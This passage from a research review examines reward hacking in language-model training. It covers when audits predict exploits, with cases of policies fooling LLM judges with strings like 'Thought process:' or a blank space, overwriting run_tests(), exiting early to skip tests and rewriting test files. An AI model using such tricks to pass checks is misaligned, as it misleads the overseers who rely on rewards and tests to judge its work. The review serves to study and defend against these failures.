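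Experiments with ensembles show what can go wrong when a developer tests a defense only with best-of-n. An ensemble combines several reward models, in the hope that they will not all overrate the same output. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In some experiments, they also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

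Under best-of-n, the two cautious combinations showed no over-optimization up to n = 12,500, while the plain average over-optimized when the labels were noisy. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the cautious combinations reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without a noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the policy ended with a lower gold score. A developer who had tested these ensembles only with best-of-n would have thought the penalty unnecessary.

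In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five versions of a language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times to get 25 reward models per task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 outputs more than half the time. So if an audit finds that one reward model overrates a particular answer, another with the same test accuracy may not overrate it.

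Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models gave better results than single reward models with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. On a summarization task, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting policy's output 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 90% for the ensemble. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, and in some runs a larger reward model's ratings fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with the separately pretrained ensembles.

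But those ensembles did not prevent all exploits. When Eisenstein and colleagues inspected the trained policies, they found habits that the ensemble had failed to discourage:

| Training task | What the policy learned | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | Lists in about half of all answers | Lists in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data |
| Summaries people prefer | Summaries about twice as long, with longer passages copied from the source | Preferred summaries in the human data were only slightly longer than rejected ones |
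| Factually consistent summaries | Shorter summaries with fewer numbers | The starting policy's summaries were longer and more specific |

A policy can apply any of these habits to almost every prompt, so one would expect training to favor them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensembles failed because training pushed the outputs far from the human data, into regions where all the members made the same mistake. A conservative ensemble protects against an error as long as one member doesn't share it. Best-of-n can also select outputs that exploit a shared error, but only if the starting policy already produces them, while training can keep making them more common.

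### Do test scores predict the results of training?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, meaning how often it prefers the better of several prepared answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, tended to give worse results in training.

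The most detailed comparison comes from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*. They tested 113 reward models on a new benchmark and used each to pick the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The benchmark score and the average quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87. They then trained the same model by PPO with 17 of the reward models, and the relationship largely broke down:

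| Reward models | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own model family, trained on matching prompts | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 3 built on a different model, Llama 8B Instruct | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| 2 from the policy's family, trained on other prompts | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 deliberately bad ones | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The columns are averages over somewhat different sets of tasks, so reward models are compared within a column. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column. The three Llama-based reward models had the best best-of-16 results, but PPO with two of them improved the policy by less than 2 points, and with the third by 2.3. PPO with the nine matched reward models improved it by 5 to 7 points, whatever their best-of-16 results.

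Across all 17 reward models, these figures give a correlation of 0.85 between the best-of-16 and PPO results, but this depends on the three deliberately bad reward models. Without them the correlation is −0.54, and among the nine matched reward models it is −0.11, or practically none. Best-of-n could therefore identify a terrible reward model, but it did not help to choose among the decent ones. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run, so their results would not show a collapse later in the run. They also measured how useful the policies were rather than how often the policies exploited the scorer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about exploits.

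*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for reward models that have to suit individual users, did little better. It reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with at most 0.09 and 0.14 for two older data sets. All the rank correlations it lists are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the test ranked only six reward models. If so, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

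One reason for such mismatches is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while policy-gradient training also depends on their size. Suppose a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all scores between 0.50 and 0.51. Best-of-n will still pick the best answer in its sample, but an ordinary policy-gradient method will get almost no training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model's scores vary too little across the starting policy's outputs, so a more accurate reward model can be worse for training. Standard GRPO would correct for uniformly compressed scores because it divides by their standard deviation. But a reward model can separate one policy's outputs well and another's hardly at all, and the paper proves that different starting policies can therefore need different reward models.

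## Exploits that search finds and trained policies do not learn

Best-of-n sampling draws its outputs from the policy the developer intends to train, whereas many audits examine only the scorer. These audits require few resources and find real errors, but they usually find more errors than a policy learns to exploit in any one training run.

### Testing a verifier without a policy

Auditing the scorer alone is easiest to justify when the scorer is a program. For each of three tasks, Ray wrote a verifier with common bugs and a stricter version. A fuzzer then generated answers aimed at those bugs, including tool calls (structured requests to run another program) that gave the same field twice and programs that printed the expected result instead of returning it. Ray counted a candidate exploit whenever the buggy version accepted an answer that the strict one rejected.

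Averaged over ten repetitions, the buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. In the same procedure, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the math verifier's false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. For programs, refusing to count printed output lowered the rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests brought it to zero.

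Ray ran 100 trials each for mathematics and tool calls, using a search procedure that saw only the verifier's verdicts. The search found its first exploit within two queries in 94 of the math trials and 98 of the tool-call trials, and within four queries in every trial.

These results are a good reason to repair a verifier, but they are weak evidence of what a language model would learn from it. The search chose from a fixed pool of ready-made answers, called templates. If it chose at random, its 94% rate of finding an exploit within two picks implies that about three quarters of the math templates were exploits, since 1 − 0.25² ≈ 0.94. The untrained policy that Lyu and colleagues sampled used a known trick in about 1 of 9,200 answers. At that rate, two answers would include a known trick about 0.02% of the time.

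Ray's training experiment has the same limitation. It used a policy-gradient method, but the policy was a table with one logit for each template, so it was almost certain to find an exploit. Under the buggy math verifier, the average reward reached 0.97, while the strict verifier accepted only 17% of the outputs. The result confirms that rewards amplify an exploit that the policy already produces often. Ray cautions that the experiment does not estimate how often a neural network would learn an exploit.

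The false-positive rates depend on what the fuzzer generates. Ray lists eight kinds of altered tool call. As Ray added checks to the verifier one at a time, each check reduced the number of wrongly accepted calls, out of 500, by about 62. The exception was one check that removed three times as many. We would expect this pattern if the fuzzer made equal numbers of each kind. An 87% rate would then mean that the verifier accepts seven of the eight kinds, and a policy whose mistakes were mostly of the eighth kind would rarely earn a false reward.

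Ray also tested open-source checkers. One, Math-Verify, accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong by Ray's strict standard. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. Huang and colleagues used the same program as their rule-based verifier. More than 98% of the ordinary answers it accepted were right, and when they trained a policy with it as the only source of reward, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's ratings.

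### A more accurate judge that the policy exploited

Huang and colleagues went further than Ray by auditing language-model judges and then training policies against several of them. They began by having GPT-4o label 8,000 answers to math problems as right or wrong. Two people relabeled a sample of 1,000 answers, some from a science data set, and largely agreed with GPT-4o.

Among answers that the rules had rejected, the original judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted 49% of the correct ones, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. R1-Distill-Verifier, the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own outputs whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's, accepted 62% of these correct answers, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct.

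The improvement mattered less once the rules had handled most of the answers. On DeepScaleR, the set of math problems in the main training runs, the combination of rules and judge accepted 96.8% of right answers with the original judge and 97.3% with the fine-tuned one. In both cases, more than 98% of the accepted answers were right. These figures gave no sign that one of the two judges would ruin a training run.

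Each training step used eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, so the 7-billion-parameter policy had written about 3.7 million answers by the time the reward jumped, at about step 450. That is 48 times as many as in a whole run by Lyu and colleagues. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other data sets, and the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge both times. On Skywork-OR1, another set of math problems, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's rating at about step 400. The policy's best benchmark average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for training with the rules alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers physics, finance and other subjects, the two diverged at about step 200, and the gap grew to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's best score on a science test was 35.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%.

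The group then probed the judges with 13 kinds of trick on 471 problems. The table compares the four judges they also used in training. Another group had trained one of them, general-verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, after the rules rejected them | Lone symbols accepted | Gibberish accepted | Average for all 13 tricks | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
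| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 12.3% | Not exploited in one run |
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 62% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 18.8% | Exploited in all three runs |
| general-verifier | 86% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 7.7% | Not exploited in three runs |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 78% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | Not exploited in one run |

The average over all the tricks was highest for R1-Distill-Verifier, the judge that the policy exploited, which gives some support to probing. The rates for individual tricks fit less well. Lone symbols and gibberish defeated R1-Distill-Verifier. The original judge accepted lone symbols almost as often and gibberish about twice as often, yet its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's. The general-verifier judge also accepted more gibberish than R1-Distill-Verifier. Rejecting every judge that often failed a probe would have ruled out three of the four, but only one of those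 three went wrong in training.

The policy's weakness, which Huang and colleagues suspected was the cause, cannot be the whole explanation, because the same starting model learned to write both kinds of string when it trained against the fine-tuned judge. The two judges may have differed on the exact strings the policy happened to write. The probes for lone symbols, for example, average over several symbols, which could hide such a difference. Lyu and colleagues later proposed an exposure score that avoids this averaging.

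The judges' prompts may also have mattered. In the accuracy tests, the original judge's prompt included the reference answer and the submitted answer but not the question, and it had an instruction to reject nonsense such as random strings. The fine-tuned judge's prompt added the question but left out that instruction. If the training runs used the same prompts, the runs differed in more than whether the judge was fine-tuned.

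### Strings that a policy would almost never write

A gradient-based attack on a reward model starts with a string of tokens. It uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score, tries the most promising ones, keeps the best result and repeats. The resulting string doesn't have to be one that a language model would write.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied a fast version of this attack to Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. After 1,000 rounds, the best string had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for text from Llama 2-chat. Its log-probability under Llama 2-chat was about −1,340, so that model would write it about once in 10^582 attempts. The string had 133 tokens, so each was, on average, about as unlikely as a token picked at random from the vocabulary.

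They then considered a policy that uses this string in 1% of its answers and otherwise matches Llama 2-chat. Its KL divergence from Llama 2-chat would be about

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.4 nats

and its average reward would rise by only 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33), or about 0.019. (The paper gives 0.026, which does not match its own figures.) For the same KL divergence, best-of-n could choose among about 1.7 million outputs per prompt. A KL penalty would therefore discourage the string strongly, even if the policy somehow came across it.

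Kwa and colleagues had a theoretical reason to look so far from ordinary text. They prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the starting policy's outputs have a reward above t with probability 1/t². A new policy could raise the combined probability of all outputs with rewards above a million to 1 in 100,000. Those outputs alone would add at least 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. The quality of almost all the policy's answers would stay the same.

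Training might still not find such a policy. In the example, the starting policy writes an output with a reward above a million once in a trillion attempts, so even a very long training run would probably never sample one. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, but they did not train any policies.

Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in the rewards. Those of 16,000 outputs from Llama 2-chat looked roughly normal, although those of random token strings were harder to classify. They prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy better without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent in practice, so the outputs that a reward model overrates tend to be worse.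 A policy can exploit such errors with fairly ordinary text.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A policy-gradient method can find even gibberish if the starting policy produces something close to it. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote ordinary answers, and a fixed table replaced each token with another before the reward model scored the answers. The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The attacker learned by GRPO from the reward alone, without access to the reward model's parameters.

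With a random replacement table, all 800 test outputs eventually scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, averaging 43.8 against 17.5 for GPT-5. Strings of random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers, so nonsense alone was not enough for a high score, and the attacker had to find particular patterns of it.

An ordinary training run has no replacement table, so the policy would have to write such patterns itself, and its starting probability of doing so is tiny. Small steps toward them would probably not be rewarded, since most gibberish scores about 21 points below a good answer. By replacing the tokens, Zhang and colleagues made gibberish the attacker's normal output, which GRPO could then improve step by step. The attack proves that the flaw exists and that an unusual setup can make a flaw reachable.

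In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) directly compared an attacker with an ordinary policy. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. They trained the attacker from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a policy-gradient method. When an answer scored above the starting policy's average, the attacker's reward increased with the target proxy's rating and decreased with a second proxy's rating. This pushed the attacker toward answers that only the target overrated.

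Under Bukharin and colleagues' strict definition, an attack succeeds if the target scores the answer above average while the gold model scores it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on 93% of the training prompts and 100% of the test prompts. They then trained an ordinary policy for three times as many steps as had given the best results, and its answers met the definition on only 3% of the training prompts and 1% of the test prompts.

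Language models could reach the exploits in this experiment, but training gave an ordinary policy little incentive to concentrate on them, because it could also earn reward by writing better answers. The attacker would have lost reward for those answers, since the second proxy would have given them high scores. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the group kept the most extreme of four attacks on each prompt. The strict definition of an exploit also leaves out milder ones, such as unnecessary length, that an ordinary policy might well learn.

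These results show that a gradient-based or adversarially trained attack is a good way to test whether a flaw exists, but does not predict well what a policy will learn. An auditor can make the prediction more realistic by restricting the search to natural-looking text.

### Ability and propensity

An auditor can also ask a capable model to cheat, which produces readable exploits that a model can clearly carry out. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, shows how far these exploits can differ from those a model learns in training. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 planted types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checked whether a program really worked. Some exploits only required a particular comment in the code. In a harder type, the submitted program could change the inputs from which the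 verifier calculated the expected results. Every problem description contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on these problems. It varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs it gave the model feedback on a first attempt. Unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, the models learned them very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even that gap overstates how much the model cheated, because some flawed verifiers had too few tests and accepted honest programs with bugs.

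To find out why, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits and differed mainly in how often they did so without being told to.

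An audit that prompts a model to cheat measures the 35% rate, while ordinary training starts closer to the unprompted rate. EleutherAI suspects this is why learning was slow in the reinforcement-learning runs. The evidence is indirect because the fine-tuning experiments used a larger Qwen model than those runs. But the explanation fits the growth law, under which a policy takes longer to learn an exploit it rarely produces at first.

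### A bug in a video game

An earlier case comes from the Atari game Q*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents to play it using evolution strategies, which make random changes to a network's parameters and combine the versions that score best. One agent finished the first level and then jumped about, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million.

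The agent found this bug in only one of three runs and could not use it reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games with slightly different openings. Its average score in that run was 263,242, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 in the other two.

The case is weak evidence that evolution finds exploits that policy gradients miss, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not claim that it does. They trained no agents with ordinary policy gradients, but they did compare their method with an OpenAI evolution strategy that approximates a policy gradient. That strategy's best Q*bert run averaged 12,775 points. If each run had a one-in-three chance of finding the bug, three runs would all miss it about 30% of the time. Gradient-trained agents also often learn from *clipped* rewards, in which a large gain in points counts the same as a small one. Clipping would weaken their incentive to exploit the bug even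 if they came across it.

### Whether more training would change the result

A policy that has not learned an exploit when training stops might still learn it with more training. If Huang and colleagues had stopped their main run at step 400, shortly before the reward jumped, the exploit would have looked like another false alarm. The slow increase in EleutherAI's runs could also have sped up later. In the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, most of the longer runs learned a rare action that none of the shorter runs did.

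Few of the negative results come from enough runs to rule out luck. If a policy does not learn an exploit in a single run, the true chance of learning it under the same settings could be as high as 95%, because even then one run in twenty would miss it. The upper limit falls to 63% after three such runs and 35% after seven. Huang and colleagues trained against the original judge only once. They trained against general-verifier three times, but on different data, so the 63% limit is only a rough guide. They also used only one policy size, and EleutherAI's training runs went no higher than 14 billion parameters. A larger model might write the exploits more often, or carry out the difficult ones more reliably.

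More training does not always favor the exploit, however. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven attempts to get a half-billion-parameter model to exploit a flawed reward in Wordle, a word-guessing game it could already play reasonably well. The reward counted colored tiles, which mark letters that occur in the secret word, so a player could earn more by prolonging the game than by solving it. In the first attempts, prolonging the game earned only about 0.03 to 0.04 more reward than honest play, and the policy generally just got better at Wordle.

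The sixth attempt used a modified reward, under which a player who deliberately delayed the solution could earn about 3.3, compared with about 2 for a fast solver. Longer games already earned more in samples from the starting policy, so the policy could have learned the exploit. Around groups 60 to 80 of training, the average game lengthened to six turns, the maximum, and the reward rose from 2.2 to 2.8. By group 100 the average was back to 3.75 turns, and the final policy showed no exploitation. Removing the KL penalty in a seventh attempt made no difference.

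The model was capable of the exploit, because it learned to do it when fine-tuned to imitate a program that deliberately delayed the solution. The temporary rise is harder to interpret. The starting policy already took about five turns per game, so a few difficult words could account for part of the rise. Each attempt was also a single short run. Still, the exploit did not last, despite its large reward advantage and early increase.

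An exploit that is slowly becoming more common when a run ends may come to dominate the policy's answers if training continues, but one that has become rarer as honest answers improved probably will not, unless something else changes. A developer can often distinguish these cases by counting the exploit throughout the run, including attempts that the scorer rejects, and by repeating the run with different random seeds. The count is less useful for an exploit too rare to appear in the samples. If a policy writes 76,800 answers without using an exploit, its average propensity to use the exploit could still be 1 in 26,000. At that rate, a policy would attempt the exploit about 140 times in 3.7 million answers, the number that Huang and colleagues' policy wrote before it began to cheat.

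## Exploits that trained policies learn and audits missed

Policies sometimes learn exploits that no earlier check had revealed. In most published cases, nobody had searched for exploits before training, so the cases are better evidence about ordinary precautions than about thorough audits. They still give some idea of how thorough a search would have needed to be to find the exploits.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a failed training run. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times larger, as a judge to compare its answers with reference answers. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence rose sharply despite a small KL penalty. The researchers then tested the policy on 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and most of the others with a similar opening,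 such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. On 500 ordinary answers, the judge's agreement with human graders was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges of this kind, the judge was right 94.3% of the time.

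The researchers tried such answers on other judges only after the collapse. They used ten strings: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six reasoning openers, including the word "Solution" in four languages. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each judge accepted them. It omits two judges that the researchers had trained to resist such strings. MATH is a set of competition problems. The last two columns cover all ten strings on five data sets.

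| Judge | "Thought process:" on MATH | Blank space on MATH | Average | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.7 | 92.4 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.3 | 91.2 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.8 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 29.0 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 38.6 | 49.4 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.8 | 57.7 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
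| general-verifier | 55.2 | 66.8 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

The averages can mislead because a policy needs only one string that works. The general-verifier judge has a lower average than GPT-4o, but on problems from AIME, a harder competition, it accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time and never accepted a period.

The rates also depend on how the judge is set up. Removing the question from the prompt, so that Qwen2.5-72B received only the reference and the submitted answer, cut its average rate on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts raised its rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. An auditor therefore has to test the judge with the same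 prompt and settings that training will use. The effect of removing the question also makes it more plausible that prompts contributed to the difference between the two judges that Huang and colleagues compared, since the failed judge's prompt included the question.

### The hindsight objection

Three of the 14 kinds of trick that Lyu and colleagues tested in their audit come directly from training runs that went wrong. One of the three, reasoning openers such as "Thought process:", is from *One Token*. The other two, lone symbols and gibberish, were discovered by Huang and colleagues' own policy. Huang and colleagues devised the remaining 11 kinds to widen their collection, from which Lyu and colleagues took all 13.

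How much this matters depends on what one claims audits can do. Hindsight does little to weaken the claim that they can rank known exploits by which one a policy will learn first, because Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. In four of the six runs where they had taught the starting policy only two tricks, the policy first exploited a trick that researchers had invented, either an assurance from an "AI assistant" that the answer is correct or an explanation in place of an answer.

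The objection is much stronger against the claim that a list of known exploits will include every exploit the policy learns. Lyu and colleagues counted exploitation separately for each of the 14 kinds, so an exploit of a fifteenth kind could not have been recorded as the winner in any of their runs. A fairer test would be to fix the list first, then train policies on new tasks with new judges and count the exploits that are not on the list.

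An auditor may not need hindsight to find out whether a judge is broken. A blank answer is one of the first things anyone would try, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted a single space on half the questions in a data set covering many subjects. That would have been reason enough to reject it, though it would not have revealed that the policy would write "Thought Process:". GPT-4o's flaw would have been harder to find. On the same data set it accepted a blank space 9% of the time, a comma 0.3%, and "Thought process:" 29%, so an auditor who tried only punctuation might have thought it fairly safe.

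Software can extend a list of known exploits, but it tends to stay close to the examples it starts from. *One Token* searched about 1.5 million words and short sentences for ones similar in meaning to three known openers, then tested two of the five closest matches to each on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50% of the GSM8K problems and "mental process" on 16%. These strings are new, but the search could not have started without a known reasoning opener.

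### Exploits that were rare at the start

An auditor can also sample the starting policy and compare the scorer's scores with an independent check. This doesn't require a list of exploits to look for, but to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit at least once, the auditor needs about 3/p samples, where p is the probability that any one sample contains the exploit.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a programming environment in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests that grade it. The environment calls a function named run_tests(), and if the submitted program defines its own version, that version replaces the original. The prompt mentions the function's name but does not explain that the model can replace it.

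In early experiments with this environment, Qwen3-4B overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers before training. It discovered the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, after 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to evaluation problems were wrong programs that passed only because they had replaced the tests. Another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests. Models trained without the loophole almost never did this.

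At a propensity of 0.09%, an auditor would need about 3,300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. That is feasible, but it would yield only about three attempts on average, too few to measure the propensity well. An estimate with a relative standard error of 20% requires about 25 attempts, or 28,000 samples. The auditor would also have to detect the attempts. In this environment, the auditor could do so by running the original tests on every program the scorer accepted, although that would miss failed attempts and correct programs that overwrote the tests needlessly.

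Even an auditor who found the exploit might have dismissed it as too rare to be learned, because a threshold from one training setup can be wrong for another. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no trick took hold if it began with fewer than 1.92 expected rewarded answers per training step. The Qwen3-4B runs appear to have used 256 answers per step, which gives at most 0.23, about an eighth of that level. Qwen3-4B nevertheless learned the exploit within 100 steps. One likely reason is its 70 times higher learning rate, although those runs updated only a small set of added parameters, which usually requires a higher rate.

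A propensity can also come from fine-tuning data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle in which they must combine some numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model writes the expression in one program file and a second file tests it, but the model can change both. The researchers also checked every solution against the original puzzle, but didn't use the result in the reward.

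They first trained eight models directly with GRPO, and two learned to cheat. They then prepared fine-tuning data from 16,000 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. Developers often filter data this way, but the filter cannot remove solutions that pass by cheating. About 190 of the remaining solutions, or 1.2%, had passed this way.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was one of the six models that had not learned to cheat before. After fine-tuning on these examples, it still almost never cheated, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning it had started to exploit the tests, and in the final evaluation it did so 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat even after fine-tuning, and some of the smaller models cheated on fewer than 20% of the puzzles.

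Khalifa and colleagues say only that the exploit rate was nearly zero at the start of reinforcement learning. If it was 1 in 10,000, an auditor would have needed about 30,000 samples to be reasonably sure of seeing the exploit. Checking the fine-tuning data would have been far easier. Since 1.2% of the examples cheated, a random sample of 250 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that did. Here the audit could even have covered all 15,599 examples, because checking an expression takes almost no computation.

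Sampling a model before its fine-tuning might also have pointed to the wrong exploit. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test so that everything passed. The two models differ in size, so the fine-tuning examples may not be the only reason their exploits differed.

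### What laboratories saw in large runs

The same kind of exploit has turned up in large-scale training. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes a reasoning model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. The model learned to end a program before all the tests had run, and to raise an exception that made the testing software skip tests. The researchers had not described either trick to it. They were studying how to detect cheating during training rather than auditing the starting policy, so the case doesn't show how many samples an audit would have needed to find these exploits.

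In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model behaves elsewhere once it has learned to cheat in programming tasks. To make sure the model learned to cheat, they first told it about the exploits, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents describing them. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a policy would find such exploits unaided.

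In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. Their programming environment had three known loopholes. A program could return an object that tests as equal to anything, exit early with a code that signals success, or add a file that changes the testing software's results. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In another, they left the loopholes out of the prompt and instead trained the models on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about them.

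These experiments gave the models very different amounts of help:

| Experiment | What the model had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *One Token* | No description of the exploit | The policy collapsed into reasoning openers |
| Test overwriting with Qwen3-4B | The name of the test function | Learned in about 80 to 100 steps |
| Khalifa and colleagues, without fine-tuning | Both files in the prompt, no examples of cheating | Two of eight models learned |
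| Khalifa and colleagues, with fine-tuning | About 190 examples of cheating | Some models that had not cheated before now learned |
| Baker and colleagues | No description of the exploit | Learned two ways to avoid tests |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Descriptions in the prompt or in documents | Learned |
| Golechha and colleagues, prompt | Descriptions and a request not to use the exploits | All four models learned in most settings |
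| Golechha and colleagues, documents | Documents, with nothing in the prompt | Both Olmo models learned in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did |

In the last row, an auditor who tested the models with the loopholes described in the prompt would have worried about the wrong ones. Without a description, the original models never used the loopholes, and after reading the documents they did so extremely rarely. When Golechha and colleagues added descriptions, they found that the documents had made the GPT-OSS models more likely to cheat, but generally not the Olmo models. However, when training began without descriptions, only the Olmo models learned the exploits.

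Each model had only two runs, and the models started at different stages of development. OpenAI had already finished training the GPT-OSS models for release, whereas Golechha and colleagues took the Olmo models from before that stage and briefly instruction-tuned them. The researchers cannot tell which difference was responsible.

### Two models with the same ancestor

Comparing finished models is another way to look for the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that involved software tools, such as finding the cause of a fault in log files. The tasks could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

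V3 and R1-Zero come from the same pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek developed V3 mainly by fine-tuning on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman points out that all of their later training differs, so the comparison cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause of the gap in their shortcut rates. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero directly from the pretrained model, not from V3, and Thaman did not measure the pretrained model's shortcut rate. The figures therefore do not show that the rate rose from 0.6% to 13.9% during training.

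The benchmark also measures behavior on tasks that were not used in training, so R1-Zero's shortcuts may reflect a general habit and are not evidence that an audit of its training environments would have missed anything. A smaller problem is that V3's rates for single kinds of task, which are between 0.4% and 0.8%, cannot be simple shares of the steps. Thaman ran ten instances of each kind with six steps in each, and one shortcut in 60 steps would already be 1.7%.

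Thaman found that all 13 models took shortcuts more often when the honest solution required more work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from zero to 1.2%. Either of these increases could be due to chance, but an increase in all 13 models is unlikely to be. An audit that samples only easy tasks can therefore miss exploits that the same policy uses on hard ones.

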